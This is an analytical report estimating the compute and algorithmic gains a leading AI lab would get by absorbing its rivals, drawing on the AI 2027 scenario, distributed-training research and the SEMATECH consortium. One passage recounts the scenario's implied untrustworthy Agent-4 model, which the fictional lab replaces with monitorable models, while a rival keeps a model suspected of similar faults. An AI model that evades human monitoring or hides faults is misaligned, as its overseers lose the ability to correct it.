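The rivals are willing to talk because they want to keep some power and have less confidence in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain has. They agree to what the story calls soft nationalisation. The president uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The executives file no lawsuits and accept token payments, although they could have held out for enormous ones. In return, they and much of their staff join the merged project. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials,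 including the president, oversees it.

M depends on nearly every rival signing. If Google kept its 16% and the other three rivals still gave up two thirds of theirs, OpenBrain would gain about 19 points instead of 30. M would fall to 2.0, and at fourfold annual growth the merger would equal six months of growth instead of eight. Google has more reason to refuse than most because it has other businesses to supply.

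### A gradual merger in China

The Chinese merger in AI 2027 starts more than a year earlier and takes about a year to complete. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership begins to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are still finishing work on their own machines.

By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and dividing tasks among their data centres. One campus might train a new model while another generates synthetic data and a third runs experiments. Giving each campus its own job puts less load on the network than spreading one training run across all the sites. Over the following months the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

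In the scenario, the collective starts with almost half of China's AI compute. The rest runs recommendation systems for Chinese internet services or is spread over many small clusters. More than 80% of new chips go to a new central site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, rising to over 90% by the end of the year. The remaining chips go elsewhere because other companies had already placed large orders and do not want to give everything to the national effort. By August 2027 the central site holds 60% of China's compute, and DeepCent uses a further 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work.

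In this version, much of the project's compute comes from new chips. China's stock of chips doubles in a year, so a project that receives nearly all the new ones soon controls most of the total, even if it takes few existing ones. An American project could grow in the same way if the government directed new chips to it and left existing data centres alone. The gain would come more slowly, but fewer companies would have to shut anything down.

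Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give DeepCent's share before the merger, so calculating M requires an assumption. If DeepCent began with a quarter of China's compute, as in the earlier calculation for China, M is 50 ÷ 25 = 2 at the start and 75 ÷ 25 = 3 by August 2027. The increase is spread over more than a year, and part of it is growth that DeepCent would have had anyway.

Even a nearly complete merger leaves China far behind. The AI Futures Project's summary of its AI 2027 scenario gives China's central site about 10% of the world's AI compute, similar to one top American lab. The real figure may be lower, though that would not change M. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), a set of projections for a scenario about Europe, puts China's current share at about 11% measured by electric power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

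### Five times the compute, 200 against 150

After the American merger, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's newest model, Safer-3, makes AI research 200 times as fast as it would be without AI, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model. These figures alone don't show that having five times the compute makes research only a third faster.

An earlier pair of numbers from the same story shows what is wrong with that reading. In August 2027, before the merger, OpenBrain had only twice DeepCent's compute, and its speed-up was 25 to DeepCent's 10. By February, OpenBrain had five times DeepCent's compute, but the ratio of the speed-ups had fallen from 2.5 to 1.3. More compute did not cause the fall. In between, OpenBrain had given up Agent-4 and rebuilt its models in a form that humans could monitor, which reduced their performance. DeepCent suspected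 that its own model had similar faults but could not risk slowing down, so it chose a safety method that it could apply quickly with little loss of performance.

Cyberattacks, however, shift the comparison in OpenBrain's favor. American attacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow Chinese progress by about 25% in December and 40% in February. The story gives these losses separately from the speed-ups. If the speed-ups don't already include them, DeepCent's effective figure in February is 150 × 0.6 = 90, and OpenBrain is more than twice as fast. Chinese attacks and OpenBrain's own security rules also slow OpenBrain, but by less.

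DeepCent also works with a mixture of chips that are weaker than OpenBrain's and harder to connect. It built its programme on an American model that Chinese spies had stolen. OpenBrain has taken in researchers from its former rivals and hundreds of outside safety specialists.

The speed-ups are also an awkward measure of the gain from a merger, because each compares a project with the same project working without AI. A lab with five times the compute can run more experiments even without AI help, so it starts at a faster pace, and the ratio of 200 to 150 omits that advantage. Kokotajlo and colleagues call these figures highly uncertain. They come from a story in which many things change together, so they cannot isolate the effect of a merger.

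### Pooling without a leader

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of merger, in which "bridge powers" would develop frontier models together. These are countries with considerable AI talent and infrastructure but too little to compete alone. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting, and the 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

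Their economic argument is that the cost of serving a model rises with the number of users, while the cost of training it stays the same. Countries can therefore share the training, and each can pay to serve its own users from its own data centres. This avoids the main difficulty of an American merger, which would have to take chips away from paying customers to get near its ceiling.

The partnership could not do much with existing compute. The proposal counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together, as of October 2025. These numbers come from a dataset of known clusters that covers less than a tenth of the chips then running, so only the proportions are useful. The six countries together had about 7% as much compute as the United States and a third as much as China.

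No member starts as the leader, which changes what M means. If the six had equal shares, pooling would give each of them access to six times the compute it had alone, a larger multiplier than any estimate for a merger of frontier labs. But they would start with very little. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute and OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025, so a project with every AI chip in Europe would have had less than half as much as OpenAI. Europe 2031 expects European AI data centres to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI alone had a year earlier.

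Planned construction would help somewhat. The European Union intends to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. If each chip is worth 2.5 H100s, that makes 1.25 million H100-equivalents, still less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Funding is also limited. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion and project that the largest AI cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion.

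They accept that the partnership cannot match American or Chinese investment in the short term, but argue that it does not need to. It could concentrate on a few research directions and on reliability, and they cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier with less money. That may be right, but the gain would then come from better methods, and pooling would mainly give the partnership enough compute to try them. The plan is therefore of little use for estimating how much compute a leading project would gain by absorbing its rivals.

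### Why the estimates differ

All of these estimates fit one formula:

M = usable share ÷ leader's share

Both shares must refer to the same total, whether that is the world's compute or one country's. For comparison, the table also includes the count of the five American labs at the end of 2025. The last column uses the supplement's growth rate for the world's compute stock.

| Estimate | Usable share | Leader's share | M | Time equivalent at 4× a year | Time equivalent at 2.25× a year |
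|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, merger alone | not given | not given | 4–5 | 12–14 months | 21–24 months |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain | 50% of world | 20% | 2.5 | 8 months | 14 months |
| The same, with all US compute usable | 70% of world | 20% | 3.5 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, DeepCent at the start | 50% of China | 25% (assumed) | 2 | 6 months | 10 months |
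| Kokotajlo and colleagues, DeepCent in August 2027 | 75% of China | 25% (assumed) | 3 | 10 months | 16 months |
| Abecassis and colleagues, six equal members, against one of them | all of the pool | 17% (assumed) | 6 | 16 months | 27 months |
| All of Europe, against OpenAI | 5% of world | 11% | 0.5 | 7 months behind | 12 months behind |
| Five US labs, end of 2025 | 38% of world | 11% | 3.5 | 11 months | 19 months |

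The estimates of 2.5 and 5 differ mostly because the leading lab's share of compute differs. AI 2027 treats five sevenths of American compute as usable. At the end of 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the world's compute and OpenAI used 11%, so the same rule gives a usable share of 54% and an M of 4.9. When the merger happens in the story two years later, the leader has nearly doubled its share and M has fallen by half. Berg and Ho wrote in mid-2025 and Kokotajlo and colleagues described late 2027, so the two estimates disagree less than they seem to.

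The share of compute counted as usable matters almost as much. In AI 2027, counting 50% instead of 70% lowers M by a full point, or about three months at fourfold growth. AI 2027 gives reasons for leaving out those 20 points but no measurements. Engineering tests can reduce the uncertainty, at least for chips that are of different makes or far apart.

The time equivalents are less certain than M because nobody knows which growth rate will apply. World computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. At that rate, OpenBrain's gain would be worth nine months. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in capacity, measured in electric power, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print advanced chips are scarce. If chips also do 40% more with each watt every year,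 as Berg and Ho assumed, computing capacity would be growing about 1.75-fold a year by then.

A late merger could therefore save more time than an early one, even with a smaller M. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* had superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Its later *AI 2040* (2026), which recommends that the United States and China slow down together, puts it in 2030 if they do not. By then the leader's share may be so large that a merger only doubles its compute. If compute is growing 1.75-fold a year, that doubling would save 15 months. The 3.5-fold gain available at the end of 2025 would have saved 11 months, because compute was quadrupling every year.

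## Engineering tests of pooling chips across sites and hardware types

AI 2027's multiplier of 2.5 sets aside some American chips as unusable, but it counts every chip the merged project acquires at full value. In practice those chips are in other cities, many are of a different make, and they run software written for another company's models. The simplest correction is to give the rivals' compute an efficiency, e. This is the work the project gets from that compute, as a fraction of what the same capacity would do in the leader's own clusters:

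M = (leader's compute + e × rivals' compute) ÷ leader's compute

If the leader has 20 units, adds 30 and gets 70% efficiency from them, then:

M = (20 + 0.7 × 30) ÷ 20 = 41 ÷ 20 = 2.05

At fourfold annual growth, the merger is then worth about six months of growth instead of eight. The 70% is an assumption, and the right figure depends heavily on what the project uses the chips for.

### Links between distant sites

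A large training run usually splits each batch of text among many groups of chips, a method called data parallelism. Each group holds a copy of the model and works out how its part of the batch should change the weights. All the groups exchange results before the next batch begins. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explains that every connection on a route adds a fixed delay, and longer routes have more connections.

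Ordinary internet links are far too slow to exchange a large model's updates every second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that in one second a 10-gigabit business connection could carry the updates for a model of at most 560 million parameters (weights), whereas Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had 2 trillion. Slow links also badly hamper some other ways of dividing the work. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that when long texts were split among eight chips, training was over 20 times slower on a 300-megabit link than on a 100-gigabit network, although compressing the data almost closed the gap.

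Dedicated fibre solves most of the problem. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of cable. A 100-day run would process a batch about every five seconds, and the design allows a quarter of a second for each exchange of updates, which would slow the run by 5% at most. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the whole route. Sending the updates for a 72-trillion-parameter model in the remaining time requires 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

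That design exists only on paper, but labs have already trained models across shorter distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that all work on one training job. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone holds about 769,000 H100-equivalents, or 44% of the total OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

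More companies will soon have such links because clusters of over 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). However, each company connects its own sites, and rivals have had no reason to lay cable to one another. A merged project could easily afford the fibre but might wait a long time for permits to lay it across several states. Until the fibre was in place, the project would need a training method that works over slow links.

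### Training with less communication

The best-studied method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others, then calculates how much its parameters have changed from the last shared version. The sites average these differences, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. Every site then continues training from the updated model.

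The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training models of different sizes with an exchange every 30 steps. The table gives the change in prediction error compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
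|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Error falls slowly as compute rises, so making up for even these small percentages takes a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. The penalty shrinks as models grow. Interpolating between the two largest sizes in the table suggests a factor of about 1.3 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Charles and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo beat ordinary training while cutting communication more than 100-fold.

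This penalty also applies to the leader's own chips, unlike the penalty from a hardware mismatch. With a penalty of 1.5, the 50 units in the example are equivalent to 33 in a single run, which gives an M of 1.67 even if every chip is identical. The true loss would be smaller if the leader's sites were already far apart and incurred part of the penalty before the merger.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that lets each site work at its own pace. Groups of chips send parts of the model to a central synchroniser, which merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. Training with eight groups matched ordinary training for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter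 model across four US regions, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

All these models are small. The 9-billion-parameter run used 141 billion tokens (pieces of text), or about 8e21 FLOP. That is over 10,000 times less than 1e26 FLOP, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The results improve with size, but a project that relied on the method for a frontier run would be extrapolating far beyond these tests.

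### Chips of different makes

About half of the compute that OpenAI's four rivals had at the end of 2025 came from non-Nvidia chips. DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents, almost entirely in Google's own TPUs, and Anthropic's Indiana campus had 470,000 H100-equivalents in Amazon's Trainium chips. Together they made up 47% of the rivals' total.

Even chips from one manufacturer are hard to combine if they come from different generations. They differ in speed, memory and connections, so software has to give each one a suitable share of the work (Guo, 2025, *Zorse*). Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU. The slowest groups of chips ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when the synchroniser waited for all eight groups. Waiting only briefly for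 late groups raised this to 100%, and the model was about as good. Removing that short wait made the model much worse, especially at tasks with images.

Chips from different manufacturers are harder to combine, partly because their specifications are a poor guide to their real speed. *MemX* (2026) tested two makes of chip with a nominal speed ratio of 1.17 to 1. In training, one was about 1.9 times as fast as the other, because its software was more mature and its low-level code more efficient. Relative to the faster chip, the slower one reached only 61% of the speed its specification implied. H100-equivalents are also based on specifications, so counting the merged project's chips in those units could overstate their capacity in the same way.

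Chips from different manufacturers also have trouble exchanging data. Each manufacturer's software library for this does not work with other companies' chips, according to *HetCCL* (2026). *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) presents a workaround that sends data directly between AMD and NVIDIA chips without first copying it into the host computers' memory. A project could also put each make of chip in its own DiLoCo group, so that different makes would rarely need to exchange data.

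### Moving the software

Meta began running finished models on AMD chips in 2024 and needed about two years to get from there to training on them at scale. In October 2026, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reported production training on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips, which on paper are about as fast as Nvidia's B200. AMD has tools that translate Nvidia code automatically, but the translated programs often run slowly, partly because Nvidia chips execute threads in groups of 32 and AMD chips in groups of 64.

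Meta's engineers rewrote low-level code and changed the recommender models to use the AMD chip's larger memory. This made training up to 1.5 times as fast as after direct translation, and the AMD chips then averaged 101% of the B200's speed. Recommender models are harder to move to a different type of chip than language models because their structure is irregular. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X chips.

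Trainium has developed similarly. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its services and part of its reinforcement learning on these chips. The chips were less suitable for research, because researchers constantly try new model designs that the software did not support well. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026), published in October, announced native support for PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use. Chen and Patel tried the latest Trainium chips for a couple of weeks and liked them, but found the software far less mature than Nvidia's.

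Moving to a new type of chip can be very slow for small teams. *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* (Tong and Zheng, 2026) describes thousands of hours of debugging and tuning. A merged project would be much better placed because it would inherit Google's and Anthropic's engineers, provided they stayed. AI also speeds up the work. At Meta, AI agents compile the translated code, fix errors until it runs, and write substitutes for missing libraries. Moves that start now should therefore take less time than Meta's did.

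An efficiency of 70% thus seems reasonable for the first months on unfamiliar chips but too low after a year or two. It is also too low for rivals that use the same chips as the leader. If the discount applies only to the TPUs and Trainium chips identified above, M for the five American labs at the end of 2025 falls from 3.5 to 3.2. Applying it to all the rivals' compute would lower M to 2.8.

### Failures in very large runs

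In a tightly coupled run, one broken machine can stop all the others. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training of its Muse Wonder models was interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which is once every 28 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Meta still got useful work from more than 85% of its computing time in pre-training (the first pass over the data) and more than 90% in reinforcement learning.

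A merged project would have more chips and therefore more chip failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated these failures in one large group of chips, which drops failed chips and continues with the rest, and in eight groups that work independently.

| Simulated chips | Useful time, one group | Useful time, eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
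| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

Quadrupling the number of chips from 150,000 to 600,000 gives only 3.1 times as much useful work in a single group, but 3.8 times as much in eight groups.

The simulation's assumption that each chip fails once a year is pessimistic, because at Meta's rate the average GPU causes an interruption only about once in five years. At that rate, 1.2 million GPUs would fail as often as about 220,000 of the simulated chips, and even a single group would do useful work more than 80% of the time. Rivals' clusters could be less reliable than Meta's, especially in the first months under new management, but dividing the run into groups would limit the damage.

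### Work that divides easily

A single enormous training run is the hardest way to use pooled chips, but labs use most of their compute for other things. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a shift from one huge job to several kinds of work, including reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which the company can assign to different sites. Running experiments and serving customers require no links between sites if each job fits in one data centre.

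In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems, and a trainer uses the scored attempts to improve the weights. The copies can run far from the trainer because it mainly has to send them the new weights. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with trainers in one data centre and attempts in another. Chips waited 7.8 seconds for new weights in a 68-second step, and a better way of sending the weights cut the step to 60 seconds.

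Slower links need a different solution. *AuroraRL* (2026) ran the trainer in the United States and placed the chips that make attempts first in Canada alone, then across Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. A standard system lost 83% of its throughput. The paper's own system sends only the weights that have changed. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a 10-gigabit link, sending them took 0.25 seconds, compared with 17.3 seconds for all the weights. Reinforcement learning can also run on scattered machines over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 of them to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

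The table shows how these differences affect M when a leader with 20 units adds 30. The efficiencies in the first two rows are rough judgements based on these tests, and the last two rows use the DiLoCo penalty of 1.5 for eight copies.

| Use of the pooled compute | Efficiency of the added chips | M | Time equivalent at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experiments or serving | 95% | 2.4 | 8 months |
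| Reinforcement learning across sites | 90% | 2.35 | 7 months |
| One training run, fast links, mixed chips | 70%, and the whole run 5% slower | 1.95 | 6 months |
| One training run, slow links, identical chips | 100%, and the whole pool divided by 1.5 | 1.7 | 4 months |
| One training run, slow links, mixed chips | 70%, and the whole pool divided by 1.5 | 1.4 | 3 months |

Pooling therefore raises research capacity more than it raises the size of the largest run. The project could also avoid the hardest case by moving work between chips. Suppose the leader uses 10 of its 20 units for research, including 1 for final training runs. After the merger, it could move its experiments to the rivals' chips and use up to 10 of its own units for one run, on hardware its engineers know. Without the merger, it would have to stop its experiments to do this.

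Chips that serve customers could also help with training when demand is low. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of chips and added others intermittently, to simulate chips that are free only at night. When the extra chips quadrupled the total, they cut training time by 38% with Decoupled DiLoCo and by 20% with ordinary training.

### Bringing commercial sites up to national-security standards

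A national project might have to exclude many rival data centres from its most sensitive work, however well their chips performed. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of the company Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, data centre executives and former intelligence officers. They conclude that a project needs new data centres because "security can't be bolted on later". Many of the measures they consider necessary would take months or years to implement. The supply chain is a particular problem because American data centres depend on Chinese components that could be used for spying or sabotage, and moving production to the United States would take years.

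Housing the five labs' 6.1 million H100-equivalents would take about eight sites the size of Microsoft's in Atlanta, with a total of around 5 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI uses for ordinary data centres, the buildings would cost about $61 billion, not including chips or extra security. A government could afford that, and the construction delay would probably be a bigger problem than the cost.

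Suppose the rivals' 30 units stay out of use while engineers secure them, and the leader's 20 units keep quadrupling every year. After six months the leader has 40 units, and adding the rivals' units at 70% efficiency gives an M of 61 ÷ 40, or 1.5. After a year the leader has 80 units, and M falls to 101 ÷ 80, or 1.3. New chips that the rivals had already ordered would reduce the drop in M if the project could install them in secure buildings from the start.

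Harris and Harris believe that existing sites cannot be made secure enough. Others may dispute this judgement, since Harris and Harris strongly favour early investment in security and draw much of their evidence from anonymous interviews. A project could also protect some sites more than others, keeping its best models in a few secure sites and serving customers with older models elsewhere. This would work less well for reinforcement learning, which divides easily among distant sites only because each site receives a copy of the latest weights, and a spy would want to steal those weights most.

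## What pooling algorithms and ending duplicated research could add

A merged project would also acquire its rivals' unpublished training methods and experiment records. These could raise effective compute without extra chips, and researchers could start using many of them before engineers had secured or connected any data centres.

### Counting each gain once

M already includes the gain from replacing rivals' less efficient algorithms with the leader's, because it is calculated as if every chip taken from a rival ran the leader's algorithms.

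That hidden gain can be large. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5e26 FLOP, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released a month later, with 6.6e25. Yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. If they are right, xAI's chips would have done over seven times as much useful training with OpenAI's methods and data. But calculating M with OpenAI as the leader already counts xAI's chips at OpenAI's efficiency, so multiplying by seven would count the improvement twice.

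The leader itself gains only from methods that it lacked. If A is the factor by which those methods raise its efficiency, then:

effective-compute multiplier = M × A

With a hardware multiplier of 2.5 and new methods that make training 1.3 times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 2.5 × 1.3 = 3.25. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold annual growth in effective compute, a 3.25-fold gain would take about six months and a 2.5-fold gain a little under five, so the new methods save about six weeks.

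A can be the product of several small improvements if they work together. Three methods worth 10% each give 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how well improvements combine by training models on different pairings of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Simply adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores, so a lab with better data and a lab with a better design could probably both benefit from a merger.

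These were tiny models, trained with at most 1e19 FLOP, and some methods improve efficiency more at one scale than another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 1e20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 1e25. A method that a small rival found barely useful could therefore be valuable to a merged project with much larger runs.

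### How far apart the leading labs are

The best public models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at most about two and a half months apart in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's index, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the three-point gap equals 2.6 months of progress.

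Progress seems to have been faster in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. That implies progress of about two points a month, which would put Google only six weeks behind.

Such small gaps are hard to measure. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5's score, for example, is 158 to 169, although errors that shift every model's score equally would not affect the gaps. The apparent gap also depends on which lab released a model most recently. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 suggests reducing this problem by comparing smoothed trends.

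The labs are also close on other measures. Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in a ranking based on human votes. Under the Elo formula used in chess, that gap means voters would prefer the first model to the fourth 53% of the time. The top position on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

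Similar overall scores can hide different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version it scored 164, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Each company may know something about training that the other doesn't, or they may have chosen different priorities.

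### Estimates of each lab's "secret sauce"

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure the advantage each company gets from its own methods. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then used a regression to divide the differences in scores among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the company that made the model, and whatever was left over.

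Compute explained 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. Company effects explained 14% to 18% of the differences among models in general. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period.

The regression's company effects imply that, compared with small developers, xAI used compute about 13 times as efficiently, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9 times and Google 6 times. The highest is only about twice the lowest. However, the standard error on OpenAI's effect alone corresponds to a factor of more than seven, so the ranking means very little. For many proprietary models, the regression also relies on outsiders' guesses about size and training data.

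The study leaves out reasoning models, which have accounted for much of the progress since then. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. If so, methods now matter more than Mertens and colleagues found, and labs have more to learn from one another.

### Why a small gap can hide a large gain

Suppose two labs have equal compute and start from the same methods. Each then finds a different way to train 1.3 times as efficiently. Their models get the same scores, yet each lab would gain another factor of 1.3 by learning the other's method. If both had found the same method, their scores would also be equal, but neither would gain anything from sharing.

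If a rival matched the leader in compute and everything else but also had a method that made training ten times as efficient, its models would be far ahead. So when the gap between their models is small, the rival can have a very valuable method only if it is worse in other ways, has much less compute, or has not yet released a model that uses the method.

There is some direct evidence that valuable secrets exist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". However, Anthropic has an interest in being cautious, and the redactions do not show how much a competitor would gain.

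OpenAI may also have found something important. It published figures for how well 13 of its models, after pre-training, predict a fixed set of text from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. New methods, better data and larger training runs could each have contributed. Any secret method behind the faster fall would raise A only if the leader were a lab other than OpenAI.

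Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response, but it does not show which lab has the better methods. Each company measured the error on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A merged project could test all the labs' models on the same text within days and compare how much compute each had needed. Until then, outsiders have to estimate A from how long secrets last.

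### How much the leader might lack

The leader lacks a rival's method only until it learns of the method or finds it independently. Knowledge spreads through papers, rumours and researchers who change employers. The four-month lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how fast this happens, although developers can also catch up by training on a better model's output without learning how that model was made.

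Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 3.2 a year, the rate Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024, and a rival's methods stay secret for four months. In that time the rival's efficiency rises by a factor of 1.47. If the leader has independently found half the improvements, the ones it lacks would raise its efficiency by a factor of 1.21, the square root of 1.47. The table shows other cases.

| How long methods stay secret | Part of the rival's recent progress that the leader lacks | A | Effective-compute multiplier if M is 2.5 |
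|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | a quarter | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | half | 1.21 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | a quarter | 1.33 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | half | 1.78 | 4.4 |

These figures cover one rival. Several rivals would contribute more if their secrets differed, but some rivals would have made the same discoveries. Faster algorithmic progress would also raise every value of A. An A of 1.3 is therefore plausible, but no direct measurement supports it.

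The gain from methods is also more temporary than the gain from chips. If the leader would have learned a method four months later anyway, the merger only gives it that method four months sooner. Without the merger, the rivals would have kept their chips.

### What happens when rivals stop repeating experiments

Ending duplicated research gives the project no advantage over the former leader beyond M. Suppose the leader has 20 units of research compute and its rivals have 30, half of which they spend on experiments that the leader has also run. After the merger, those 15 units can do something new, which is a real saving for the country as a whole. But M is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 only if all 50 units do useful work for the project, so it already includes the gain from redirecting those 15.

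M can even overstate the gain in research, because the leader was already learning from its rivals. If the results that reached it were worth a fifth of the rivals' research compute, it effectively had 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 26 units before the merger, and going to 50 multiplies that by 1.9. If they were worth two fifths, the factor is only 1.6. Diminishing returns to research would reduce the benefit further. This correction doesn't apply to the size of a training run, since the leader could not train a model on its rivals' chips before the merger.

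The project also gains from the rivals' records of failed experiments. Companies have little reason to tell competitors which ideas did not work, so the leader may be about to use compute on an idea that a rival has already abandoned. Access to the records would provide a one-time saving of that compute.

### SEMATECH

The best-studied American case of rivals sharing research is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 US chip makers formed with the federal government in 1987, when Japanese companies were taking their market. The Defense Department paid just under half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, up to $15 million each, and lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing technology and did not design or sell chips. Members remained competitors and could do any research they liked on their own.

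Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways the Sematech consortium might have affected its members' research spending. It might have committed them to spend more on research that benefits the whole industry, which each company would prefer to leave to the others. Or it might have let them share results and spend less.

They compared members with non-members, using accounts from 71 US chip companies between 1970 and 1993. Only six of the 14 members were in the sample, because the others were not mainly chip companies or did not appear in the data. They adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year.

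Membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales, depending on the years and method. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as typical, which came to about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of the industry's research spending. They concluded that members had mainly avoided duplication.

The $300 million is what members saved after paying their contributions of about $100 million, so they must have cut their own research by roughly $400 million. A joint programme costing $200 million took its place. If the companies learned as much as before, each dollar of joint research replaced about two dollars of separate research. This ratio is rough because the spending estimate covers six members and the budget covers all 14.

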